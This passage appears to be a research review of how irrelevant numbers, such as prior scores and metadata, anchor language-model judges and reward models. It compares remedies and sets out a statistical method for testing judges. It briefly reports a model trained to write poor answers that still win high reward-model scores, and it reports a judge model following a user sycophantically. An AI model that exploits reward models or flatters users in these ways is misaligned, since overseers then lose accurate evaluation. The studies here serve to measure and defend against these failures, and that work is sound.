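Adversarial training finds answers that a reward model scores wrongly and adds them to its training data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write poor, unusual answers that still earned high rewards, and this worked even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Training on these answers made reward models more robust. The study doesn't mention numerical anchors. Its method could in principle reveal that a number inside an answer raises the reward, but it changes only the answers, so it would not reveal a problem caused by a number in the prompt.

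*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) needed few additional training examples, adding 4,253 to one dataset of 42,537, whereas an earlier method expanded the same dataset eightfold. The resulting reward model was more robust on average to four kinds of altered input that differed from its original training data, but the paper doesn't report a test on irrelevant numbers.

Zhou and colleagues used a more targeted method, adding known biases to the worse answers and training judges not to reward them. This reduced bias in both kinds of judge while largely preserving their general accuracy. One of the biases is a preference for specific details, including numerical ones, so the method is more relevant to irrelevant numbers than most. But the training and the benchmark use the same list of biases, so the results are little evidence that the method would stop a ticket ID or a date from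 skewing a judge.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, which trains a reward model to treat two answers as tied when they differ only in something irrelevant. Its tests included the transformations from *reWordBench*, so they covered a wide range of formats but not irrelevant numbers. It would be easy to extend the method to numbers inside answers by labelling two copies of an answer as tied when they differ only in an irrelevant number. Both answers in a pair would normally share any number in the prompt, so training against that effect would also require comparing rewards for the same answer under different prompts.

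## What removing the number, warning the model and longer reasoning achieve

Developers who use someone else's model as a judge usually can't retrain it, but they can change what goes into its prompt, how it works towards a grade and what their software does with the result. Keeping irrelevant numbers out of the prompt is the most reliable of these changes. Warning the model about them has mixed results, and the evidence for longer reasoning is weaker than it first appears.

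### Removing the number

Leaving an irrelevant number out of the prompt keeps it from influencing the judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend omitting irrelevant metadata wherever the workflow allows. They did not test removal as a separate remedy, but in their condition without metadata, the judge saw exactly what it would see after removal.

Sometimes the workflow needs the number for another purpose. For example, a revision loop needs the attempt number to limit retries, and a dashboard may display the earlier scores. The software can store both without copying them into the prompt. If the judge also has to comment on progress since the last draft, the software can request the grade first and send the history in a later message, so that the history can't affect the grade.

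An earlier score of the same draft can also be useful evidence. In that case the judge can grade without seeing it, and the software can combine the two scores afterwards. If a developer gives the judge three times the weight of the earlier evaluator, a 4.5 from the judge and a 3.5 from the evaluator become

0.75 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 4.25

The developer then knows how much the earlier score counted. A judge shown the 3.5 gives it a weight that nobody chose and that may vary between answers. Software can't average labels such as "compliant" and "prohibited", but it can send disagreements to a person.

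Some numbers cannot be removed, such as the figures inside an answer. Deleting a score but keeping its critique may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 also followed wrong labels that contained no numbers.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

A warning to ignore the number should help a judge that would otherwise treat it as evidence or an instruction. Step-by-step reasoning should help by making the judge collect evidence from the answer before choosing a grade.

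Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning and a step-by-step prompt on the summary for which GPT-4.1's grade had risen and fallen with the prior score. In the warning, they told the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment". In the step-by-step prompt, they told it to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. They ran each prompt 100 times without metadata and 100 times with each of four prior scores.

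| Prompt | Average without metadata | Average with a prior score | Shift | Estimate after a 1.0 | Estimate after a 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 3.08 | 4.55 |

(The last two columns come from a straight line through each average, using the slope that the team reported.)

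The warning left the shift about the same, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by almost half. Step-by-step reasoning also nearly doubled the dose response, so the judge seems to have relied more heavily on the size of the prior score.

The warning stopped the judge from responding to the size of the prior score, but the judge still marked the summary down. With the ordinary prompt, the estimated grade is 0.78 points higher after a prior score of 3.9 than after a 1.0. With the warning, that difference disappears, but both grades are still about 0.46 points below what the same judge gave with no prior score in its prompt. A researcher who compared only high and low prior scores would get an anchoring index of about zero and might conclude that the warning had worked.

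The warning raised the grade by a quarter of a point even when there was no metadata to disregard, so comparing the 4.043 with the ordinary prompt's 4.245 would misleadingly suggest that the warning removed half of the shift. A real revision loop would probably use the same warning in every round. The summary would then get a 4.50 as a first draft, when no earlier score exists, and a 4.04 if it were resubmitted unchanged.

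The warning did much better on the compliance data. For the 219 samples that the older classifier had labelled correctly, the team showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. This lowered its accuracy by 7.76 percentage points with the ordinary prompt, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and zero with the warning (95 percent confidence interval −5.02 to +4.58). The zero is a net figure, because GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label on seven of the 163 samples it had judged correctly without a label, but corrected its judgment on enough others to offset these errors.

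The warning helped less with the 222 samples that the classifier had got wrong. Seeing the classifier's label reduced the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7 to 22.5 percent with the warning, compared with a fall from 21.6 to 11.3 percent without it. The reported percentages for the two groups give these totals for all 441 samples:

| Prompt | Correct with no earlier label | Correct with a wrong earlier label |
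|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 215 | 175 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 |
| Step by step | 231 | 187 |

Removing the label worked about as well as keeping it and adding the warning (215 and 213 correct). Removing the label and adding the warning worked better, with 229 correct. The last column is a worst case because every label was wrong. In a real pipeline, a warning could also discourage the judge from using correct labels.

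It isn't clear why the warning worked for compliance labels and not for the summary's score. Only one summary was tested, so another might have given a different result. Neither remedy added many tokens. On the summary, the warning used 6 percent more and step-by-step reasoning used 18 percent more.

### Warnings in forecasts and negotiations

Warnings have also worked poorly outside grading. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested them on GPT-4 and GPT-4o with twelve questions from a forecasting game. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon. Every version of this question gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and some added another player's prediction of 60°F or 76°F.

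GPT-4o's average answers after those two predictions were 15.3 degrees apart, so it nearly repeated them. The gap was 15.6 degrees when the prompt told the model to ignore the prediction and 15.9 degrees with step-by-step reasoning. The other questions gave broadly similar results. The instruction may have weakened its own effect by describing the prediction as an expert's answer.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations over goods from online classified adverts. Sellers instructed to open with a high price got better deals. Telling the buyer about this tactic recovered between about a sixth and a half of the buyer's loss, depending on the model. An opening price is relevant to a negotiation, so this doesn't establish that a warning would help against an irrelevant number.

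Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on average across four judgment biases, including anchoring. That average doesn't establish that anchoring itself got worse. The same prompts greatly reduced a different problem, the tendency to choose whichever option comes first.

The team also tried activation steering, which subtracts a bias's typical pattern from the model's activations while the model runs. This reduced biased responses by 26 to 32 percent without retraining. But it requires access to the model's internals, and correcting the judgment biases lowered a Qwen model's performance on other tasks by up to 19 percentage points.

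### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to a popular account of human bias, fast intuition causes bias and slow deliberation corrects it. If the same were true of language models, longer reasoning should reduce anchoring.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models from four families, using 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases. Kraishan gave the reasoning models limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many they used.

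The token limits did not reliably indicate how much the models reasoned, so Kraishan based the analysis on the tokens they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000 tokens even when the limit was zero.

The anchoring score is the change in the chosen option when the scenario includes an anchor, as a share of the whole scale. It averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an eleven-option scale, and was positive in all seven models. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Across all six biases, the reasoning models' bias scores averaged 0.031 higher than those of their ordinary counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.157).

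Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering did slightly better. This one extra line lowered the anchoring score by 0.015. The score fell in all five anchoring scenarios, but five are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result was just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). The reduction was less than a tenth of the original effect and would amount to 0.06 points on a grading scale from 1 to 5.

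### Why other studies found less anchoring in reasoning models

Two other studies seem to disagree with Kraishan. Huang and colleagues found clear anchoring on 22 percent of questions for Qwen3-235B and 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest rates among the eleven models they tested. Takenami and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring in negotiations.

The first study didn't compare reasoning models with otherwise similar non-reasoning models. Most of the other models were far smaller, and size alone could explain much of the gap. GPT-4o, which is large but not a reasoning model, showed anchoring on 27 percent of questions. For irrelevant numbers alone, its rate was 13 percent, slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1's 15 percent.

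The negotiation study has closer comparisons, but their results conflict. It scored the buyer on a scale where 1 means paying its target price and 0 means paying the most it would accept. A high opening price lowered the score by 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and by only 0.26 for QwQ, a reasoning model built from it. But it lowered the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 by 0.40, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. The score fell less for o1 than for GPT-4o only when the prompt revealed the seller's tactic, by 0.20 instead of 0.32. In one apartment negotiation where the prompt did this, the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,400, while o1 held out for $1,950.

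Differences between the tasks may explain the rest of the disagreement. A buyer has a target price and several turns in which to defend it. On a factual question, a model may be able to work out the answer. In both cases, reasoning can produce something to weigh against the anchor. Kraishan's scenarios ask for judgments about management, which give a model less to calculate. Kraishan also used only five anchoring scenarios and fairly short reasoning, so the result can't rule out a modest benefit.

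A judge can check a sum in an answer but can't calculate how well an essay reads. The direct evidence on judges gives little reason to think that longer reasoning helps. Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift on GPT-4.1's summary, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still lowered its grades by an average of 0.269 points in the main experiment on prior scores.

Huang and colleagues also tried adding reasoning to two small models that normally answer directly. The models first set out a standard for thinking about the question, then used it to answer. With comparison questions, this reduced the share of anchored answers from 38 to 19 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 43 to 34 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. With irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29 to 33 percent for Llama and from 35 to 50 percent for Qwen. Part of this rise may reflect less stable answers, because the test for irrelevant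 numbers counts changes in either direction. Simply telling the models to think carefully made overall results slightly worse for both.

### Several estimates instead of one

The average of several guesses by the same person can be more accurate than a single guess. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang tested a similar method on language models. Jhang prompted the models for five estimates in one response, each with a weight, and used software to calculate the weighted average.

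In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates were 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average was 1.925 percent, almost the same as the 2 percent it gave when asked for a single estimate.

The method reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B but increased it in gpt-oss-120b. When the prompt attributed the numbers to a random generator, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. The ratio of estimates after the high anchor to those after the low anchor fell from 2.15 to 1.32 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 1.03 to 1.17 for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang did not formally test either change, but did test the method on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no significant effect.

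A simple calculation suggests how the same request could help one model and harm another. Suppose the true value is 120, the anchors are 180 and 80, and a model knows the answer. Asked for one number, it says 120 and has an index of zero. Asked for five, it might include the anchor as one possibility and give it a weight of 0.2. Its averages would then be 132 and 112, and its index would be

ln(132 / 112) / ln(180 / 80) ≈ 0.20

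That is close to the index for gpt-oss-120b. The opposite happens with a model that would otherwise repeat the anchor, because any other estimates it includes reduce the anchor's influence. Nobody has shown that the two models worked this way, but if they did, the method would mainly help the models that anchor most.

Asking for more output can also make answers less accurate. In Jhang's later tests on probabilities, asking for weights raised the average error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from the request itself. In a small pilot with four problems per condition, answering on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 reduced an irrelevant anchor's effect on GPT-4o mini's averages from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

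Developers can also run the same judge several times and average the scores. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, GPT-5.4 had to score the best of four answers higher than the others. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised its accuracy from 71.7 to 81.5 percent, partly because averaging produced fewer ties, which counted as errors. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove a shift that all eight scores share. If a prior score lowers each of them by 0.4, it also lowers their average by 0.4.

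### Asking a copy that has not seen the information

Unlike a person, a language model can start again without information it has already seen. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave models a tool for doing this. The model rewrites its task without the biasing information and sends it to a fresh copy of itself, which sees only that version. The original model reads the copy's answer before giving its own.

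They tested the idea on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with different combinations of race and gender. They also asked the models about the same cases without those details, which gave a truly blind answer for comparison. The table shows the average distance from the blind answer, in logits.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
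| Instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Redacted version of the case added later in the same chat | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions reduced some average differences between groups but moved individual answers further from the blind answers. Adding a redacted version to the chat had the same drawback. This suggests deleting the number before the judge's first call, because a redacted version later in the chat may not undo its influence.

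Giving the models their blind copies' answers worked better than any of these instructions. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. However, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts for this test themselves. When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they used it in at most 35 percent of cases. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, a third of the prompts it redacted still contained gendered pronouns.

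A model can also overrule its copy. In Christian and Mazor's test of 60 disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Some sycophancy therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone.

These tests covered discrimination and sycophancy, and none involved an irrelevant number. If a developer knows which field contains the number, deleting it is simpler and takes less compute than having the judge consult a copy. A copy could be more useful when nobody can list the irrelevant numbers in advance, or when one model both manages a revision loop and grades the drafts. The model would then have to recognise which numbers are irrelevant, and it could make the grade worse by leaving out a number that matters.

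### Considering the opposite and showing both anchors

Considering the opposite means thinking of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. If an anchor works by bringing supporting facts to mind, looking for opposing facts should weaken it. In 2000, Mussweiler and colleagues reported that this technique reduced anchoring when car experts estimated a car's value. Nobody seems to have published a test of the technique on language models.

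In the closest tests, researchers asked a model to review its answer without asking for reasons against the number. Huang and colleagues found that letting models improve their first answer raised the overall share of anchored questions from 35 to 38 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40 to 48 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. Lou and Sun found no clear benefit from a similar prompt.

Lou and Sun also showed GPT-4 the high and low predictions together. This seemed to work on eight of the twelve questions, where one prediction was above and the other below the answer GPT-4 gave without them. For the temperature in Ottawa, GPT-4 answered 68.5°F on average with both predictions and 68°F with neither.

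On the other four questions, both predictions pulled the answer the same way and the method failed. In one case, GPT-4 answered 234,700 without a prediction. One prediction moved the answer to about 381,500 and the other to 522,600, even with step-by-step reasoning. With both predictions, it was 453,500, almost exactly halfway between those two answers. GPT-4 seems to have been averaging the anchors, which works only if their midpoint is close to a good answer.

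This makes the method hard to use for grading. A judge that sees a 1 and a 5 might lean towards 3, which would help only with answers that deserve about a 3. Choosing a better pair would require already knowing the right grade.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested something similar on judges by adding scored example answers to the prompt, either a good one, a poor one or both. Every version improved accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points when the judge scored each answer once, but none helped meaningfully when the judge averaged eight scores. The study measured how often the judge picked the right answer, so it doesn't show whether the examples made the judge more or less sensitive to an irrelevant number.

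### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the number out | The judge's prompt becomes the no-metadata prompt of Kapetanovic and colleagues | Best choice whenever the judge doesn't need the number |
| Grade without the earlier score, then combine the two in software | Follows from removing the number; no separate test | Best choice when the earlier score is useful evidence |
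| Warn the judge | One summary: shift of −0.457, against −0.429 without the warning. 219 compliance samples: accuracy loss fell from 7.76 points to zero | Unreliable alone; worth testing as an addition |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Same summary: shift grew to −0.633. Compliance samples: no clear improvement in the loss | Not a remedy for anchoring, and may make it worse |
| Longer reasoning | Kraishan: no reliable reduction. Takenami and colleagues: a clear benefit for QwQ, but for o1 only with a warning | Unproven for grading |
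| Restate every number | Kraishan: anchoring score fell by 0.015, *p* = 0.057 | Cheap, but tiny and unconfirmed |
| Ask for several estimates | Jhang: index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b | Depends on the model; untested on grades |
| Average repeated scores | GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7 to 81.5 percent | Reduces random variation but leaves a shared shift |
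| Consult a blind copy | Christian and Mazor: answers moved closer to blind ones on race and gender, and sycophancy fell | Promising, but untested on numbers |
| Consider the opposite | Some support in people; no known test on language models | Unknown |
| Show high and low anchors | Lou and Sun: worked on eight of twelve forecasts | Works only if the midpoint is about right |

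## How to test a judge for sensitivity to irrelevant numbers

Researchers have mostly tested how openly random numbers affect estimates rather than grades. A developer can test their own judge with a fairly small experiment that adds one line to the grading prompt and changes nothing else.

### Five versions of one prompt

The line containing the number needs the same position and format in every prompt, because the surrounding text and layout can affect a judge's grades. In the prior-score experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, adding the score also introduced an attempt number and a new layout, which may have influenced the grades.

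The table gives five versions of the prompt, with invented average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Added line | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No number | None | 3.50 |
| Neutral word | "Shelf label, unrelated to this answer: maple" | 3.40 |
| Unrelated number | "Shelf label, unrelated to this answer: 1" (or 5) | 3.35 after a 1, 3.45 after a 5 |
| Random number | "Output of a random number generator: 1" (or 5) | 3.30 after a 1, 3.50 after a 5 |
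| Prior score | "Score from an earlier evaluation: 1" (or 5) | 2.90 after a 1, 3.70 after a 5 |

With a high and a low value for each numbered version, every answer needs eight prompts. The comparisons between them identify different effects:

- **Neutral word against no number:** the effect of adding any line at all, here −0.10.
- **Unrelated number against neutral word:** the effect of a number's presence. The two unrelated-number scores average 3.40, so here it is zero.
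- **High against low, with the same label:** the pull of the number's size. For the random number it is 0.20.
- **Random against unrelated:** whether naming a random source changes the pull, which here rises from 0.10 to 0.20.
- **Prior score against random:** how much the pull grows when the number looks like a grade, here from 0.20 to 0.80.

This imaginary judge has a slight bias towards random numbers, but it mostly responds to what it takes for evidence.

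The words "earlier evaluation" could also lower a grade without any number. An extra version with "not recorded" in place of the score would measure the effect of the words alone. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) included a matched placebo for every kind of information they added to a judge's prompt. They report that they would have overstated three effects without these placebos.

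The high and low numbers should both be possible scores, one above and one below the answers' usual score, so that the test can show whether scores move toward the number or drop whenever any number is present. A developer worried about a particular field, such as a six-digit ticket ID, should test that field as well.

The prompts should run in random order, each in a fresh chat. If all the prompts with a prior score ran last, a change in the provider's service could look like an effect of the score. Running the no-number version twice shows how much the grades vary when the prompt stays the same.

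### Why tasks count and calls don't

Repeated calls on one answer reveal little about other answers, so the developer needs many tasks, each with its own question and answer.

Treating repeated calls as independent evidence exaggerates the precision of the result. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the problem, called the design effect:

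design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of calls per task and ρ is the correlation between results from the same task. With 100 calls on each of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 90.1. The 2,000 calls are then worth about 22 independent ones.

The analysis should therefore start by averaging the judge's scores for each version of a task and subtracting one average from the other. This leaves one difference per task, and the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Comparing two versions of the same task also removes the variation in quality between answers.

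Answers to the same question are not fully independent, so the analysis should treat them as a cluster. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

The wording of the prompt is another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors in two applications were 53 to 70 percent smaller than they should have been, because they left out variation from sources such as phrasing and the choice of judge. Testing several wordings of the added line can help show whether the result depends on one of them.

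### How many tasks

Suppose the effect of a number varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of tasks needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.1² ≈ 71

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With only 20 tasks, the smallest shift the test would detect equally often is

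(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.3 / √20 ≈ 0.19

The standard deviation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the number of tasks needed depends heavily on it. The intervals that Kapetanovic and colleagues reported for prior scores imply a standard deviation between tasks of roughly 0.1 for GPT-4.1 and 1.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With a standard deviation of 1.0, detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 785 tasks. A small pilot on separate tasks would give a better estimate.

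The calculation also assumes enough calls per task to average out the judge's own randomness. Miller's formula divides the variance from that randomness by the number of calls and adds the result to the rest of the variance. If the randomness gives the difference between two single calls a standard deviation of 0.4, the test needs about 197 tasks with one call per version, 103 with four and 79 with sixteen. It needs at least 71 tasks however many calls are made. Running each of eight prompts four times on 103 tasks would take 3,296 calls.

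When a judge gives its score without reasoning first, the developer can use the probabilities of the score digits instead of calling the judge repeatedly. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that can change the scores.

### What to report

The main result is the mean shift for each comparison, with a confidence interval. High and low numbers need separate means, since upward and downward shifts would cancel in an average. The spread of shifts across tasks also matters, because a number that raises grades by 0.3 on half the tasks and lowers them by 0.3 on the other half has a mean shift of zero.

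The anchoring index measures the pull of different anchors on a common scale. In the table, the index is 0.20 / 4 = 0.05 for random numbers and 0.80 / 4 = 0.20 for prior scores.

For a workflow with an acceptance threshold, the developer should count the decisions that flip in each direction. If ten answers go from pass to fail and ten others go from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same even though twenty decisions changed. Some decisions would flip even without the irrelevant number. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that when a judge rated some answers twice on a seven-point scale, 14 percent of the ratings changed. The developer should therefore use the flips between the two runs of the no-number version as the baseline.

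Comparing the judge's grades with human labels shows whether the number makes the judge less accurate. Correlation with the labels can miss a shift in all the grades, but the average distance from the human scores would reveal it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human essay scores, yet their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A judge can still be sensitive to the number even if its agreement with the labels improves. If a judge's grades are 0.4 points too high, a random number that happens to lower every grade by 0.4 will make it more accurate.

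Human labels also reveal judges whose scores don't change with the irrelevant number because they hardly change with anything. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of a set of research proposals the same score.

### Ceilings, refusals and unreadable outputs

Because a high number can't raise a score of 5, the test should mostly use answers with middling scores, including some near the acceptance threshold.

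The developer should choose the answers by their scores in an earlier run, because choosing them by their no-number scores in the test itself creates a false effect. Some answers would qualify only because they happened to score unusually low that time. They would tend to score higher in every other version, whatever the added line contained.

Judges sometimes refuse to grade an answer or return something the software can't read. In the prior-score experiment, 27 percent of Llama 3.2 3B's sets of three matching calls lacked at least one usable score, compared with none of GPT-4.1's. Dropping failed calls is misleading if one version of the prompt causes more of them, though it is harmless if they occur at random. A report of the test results should therefore give the number of failures for each version, and the same retry rule should apply to every version. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*,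 Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) decided in advance not to evaluate any judge with more than 1 percent invalid outputs.

Another safeguard is to replace each missing score with the least favourable score possible and check whether the conclusion still holds. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, one test of hindsight bias showed a significant effect of 1.64 percentage points with 89 of its 90 items. Filling in the missing item's score this way reduced the effect to 1.14 points, which was no longer significant.

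### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Suppose that in a test with 20 tasks, grades average 0.05 points lower when the prompt includes a random number. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.08. The result isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the test is too small to rule out a drop of 0.18, which could matter a lot for grades near a threshold.

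An equivalence test can support the claim that an irrelevant number has no meaningful effect on a judge's scores. In the procedure described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1 points, then tests separately whether the shift in scores is above −0.1 and whether it is below 0.1. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level when the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the shift lies between these bounds.

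With 20 tasks, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.06, so the test fails. If 100 tasks gave an average shift of −0.02 with the same standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.03 and the test would succeed. That still wouldn't prove the effect is exactly zero, because no test can prove that.

A shift can be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, prior scores lowered Llama 3.3 70B's grades by 0.025 points, and the whole confidence interval for that drop is well within a bound of 0.1.

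The bound should come from how the scores are used. If an answer needs at least 4.0 to pass, a uniform drop of 0.1 rejects only the answers that would have scored from 4.0 up to 4.1. A developer can count those answers and decide whether losing them is acceptable. The developer has to choose the bound before seeing the results, because afterwards it's always possible to find one wide enough to contain the interval. Kaplan fixed a bound of 0.3 on the seven-point scale before testing whether ways of speeding up a model made its answers worse.

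With a standard deviation of 0.3 and a bound of 0.1, the test needs about 78 tasks to give a judge with a true shift of zero an 80 percent chance of passing. If the true shift is 0.05, it needs about 223.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It prevents a researcher from trying several prompts and reporting the one that gave the expected result, or from deciding how to treat refusals after seeing which rule helps. The 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* show how much freedom a researcher has to make such choices.

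Researchers using Vaccaro's preregistration template state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for excluding outputs and the main statistical test. They also state how many prompts and models they tried in pilot studies. For a judge test, researchers should name one main comparison in the plan, such as high against low random numbers, and list every judge whose results they will report.

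Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because nothing else discourages people from rerunning it until they get the result they want. This is a reply to researchers who object that preregistration is pointless for such experiments.

A dishonest researcher could still run every version first and then register the one that gave the result they wanted. Preregistration makes this riskier, especially if the researcher also has to share the raw outputs, but can't rule it out.

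The researcher can allow for surprises in the plan by setting the rule for handling them beforehand. For example, if more than a fifth of the answers score above 4.5 in the pilot, the rule might be to replace them from a backup set. The researcher can also explore the data afterwards, as long as they label those results exploratory in the report.

### When the judge changes

A test result applies only to the judge configuration tested. Usami and colleagues define a judge by its model weights, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser and serving software, and treat a change in any of these as creating a new judge.

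Even a minor update can change a judge's results a lot. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2, 59 percent of the selections in the top 30 percent of proposals changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five version changes shifted the average essay score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Neither study measured sensitivity to irrelevant numbers, but there is little reason to assume it stays the same when scores and selections change this much.

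Providers also update models without changing their names, as Kaplan notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A developer can check for such changes by regularly regrading a fixed set of answers. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. The check should include the random-number prompts, because a judge's response to irrelevant numbers could change even if its ordinary grades stay the same.
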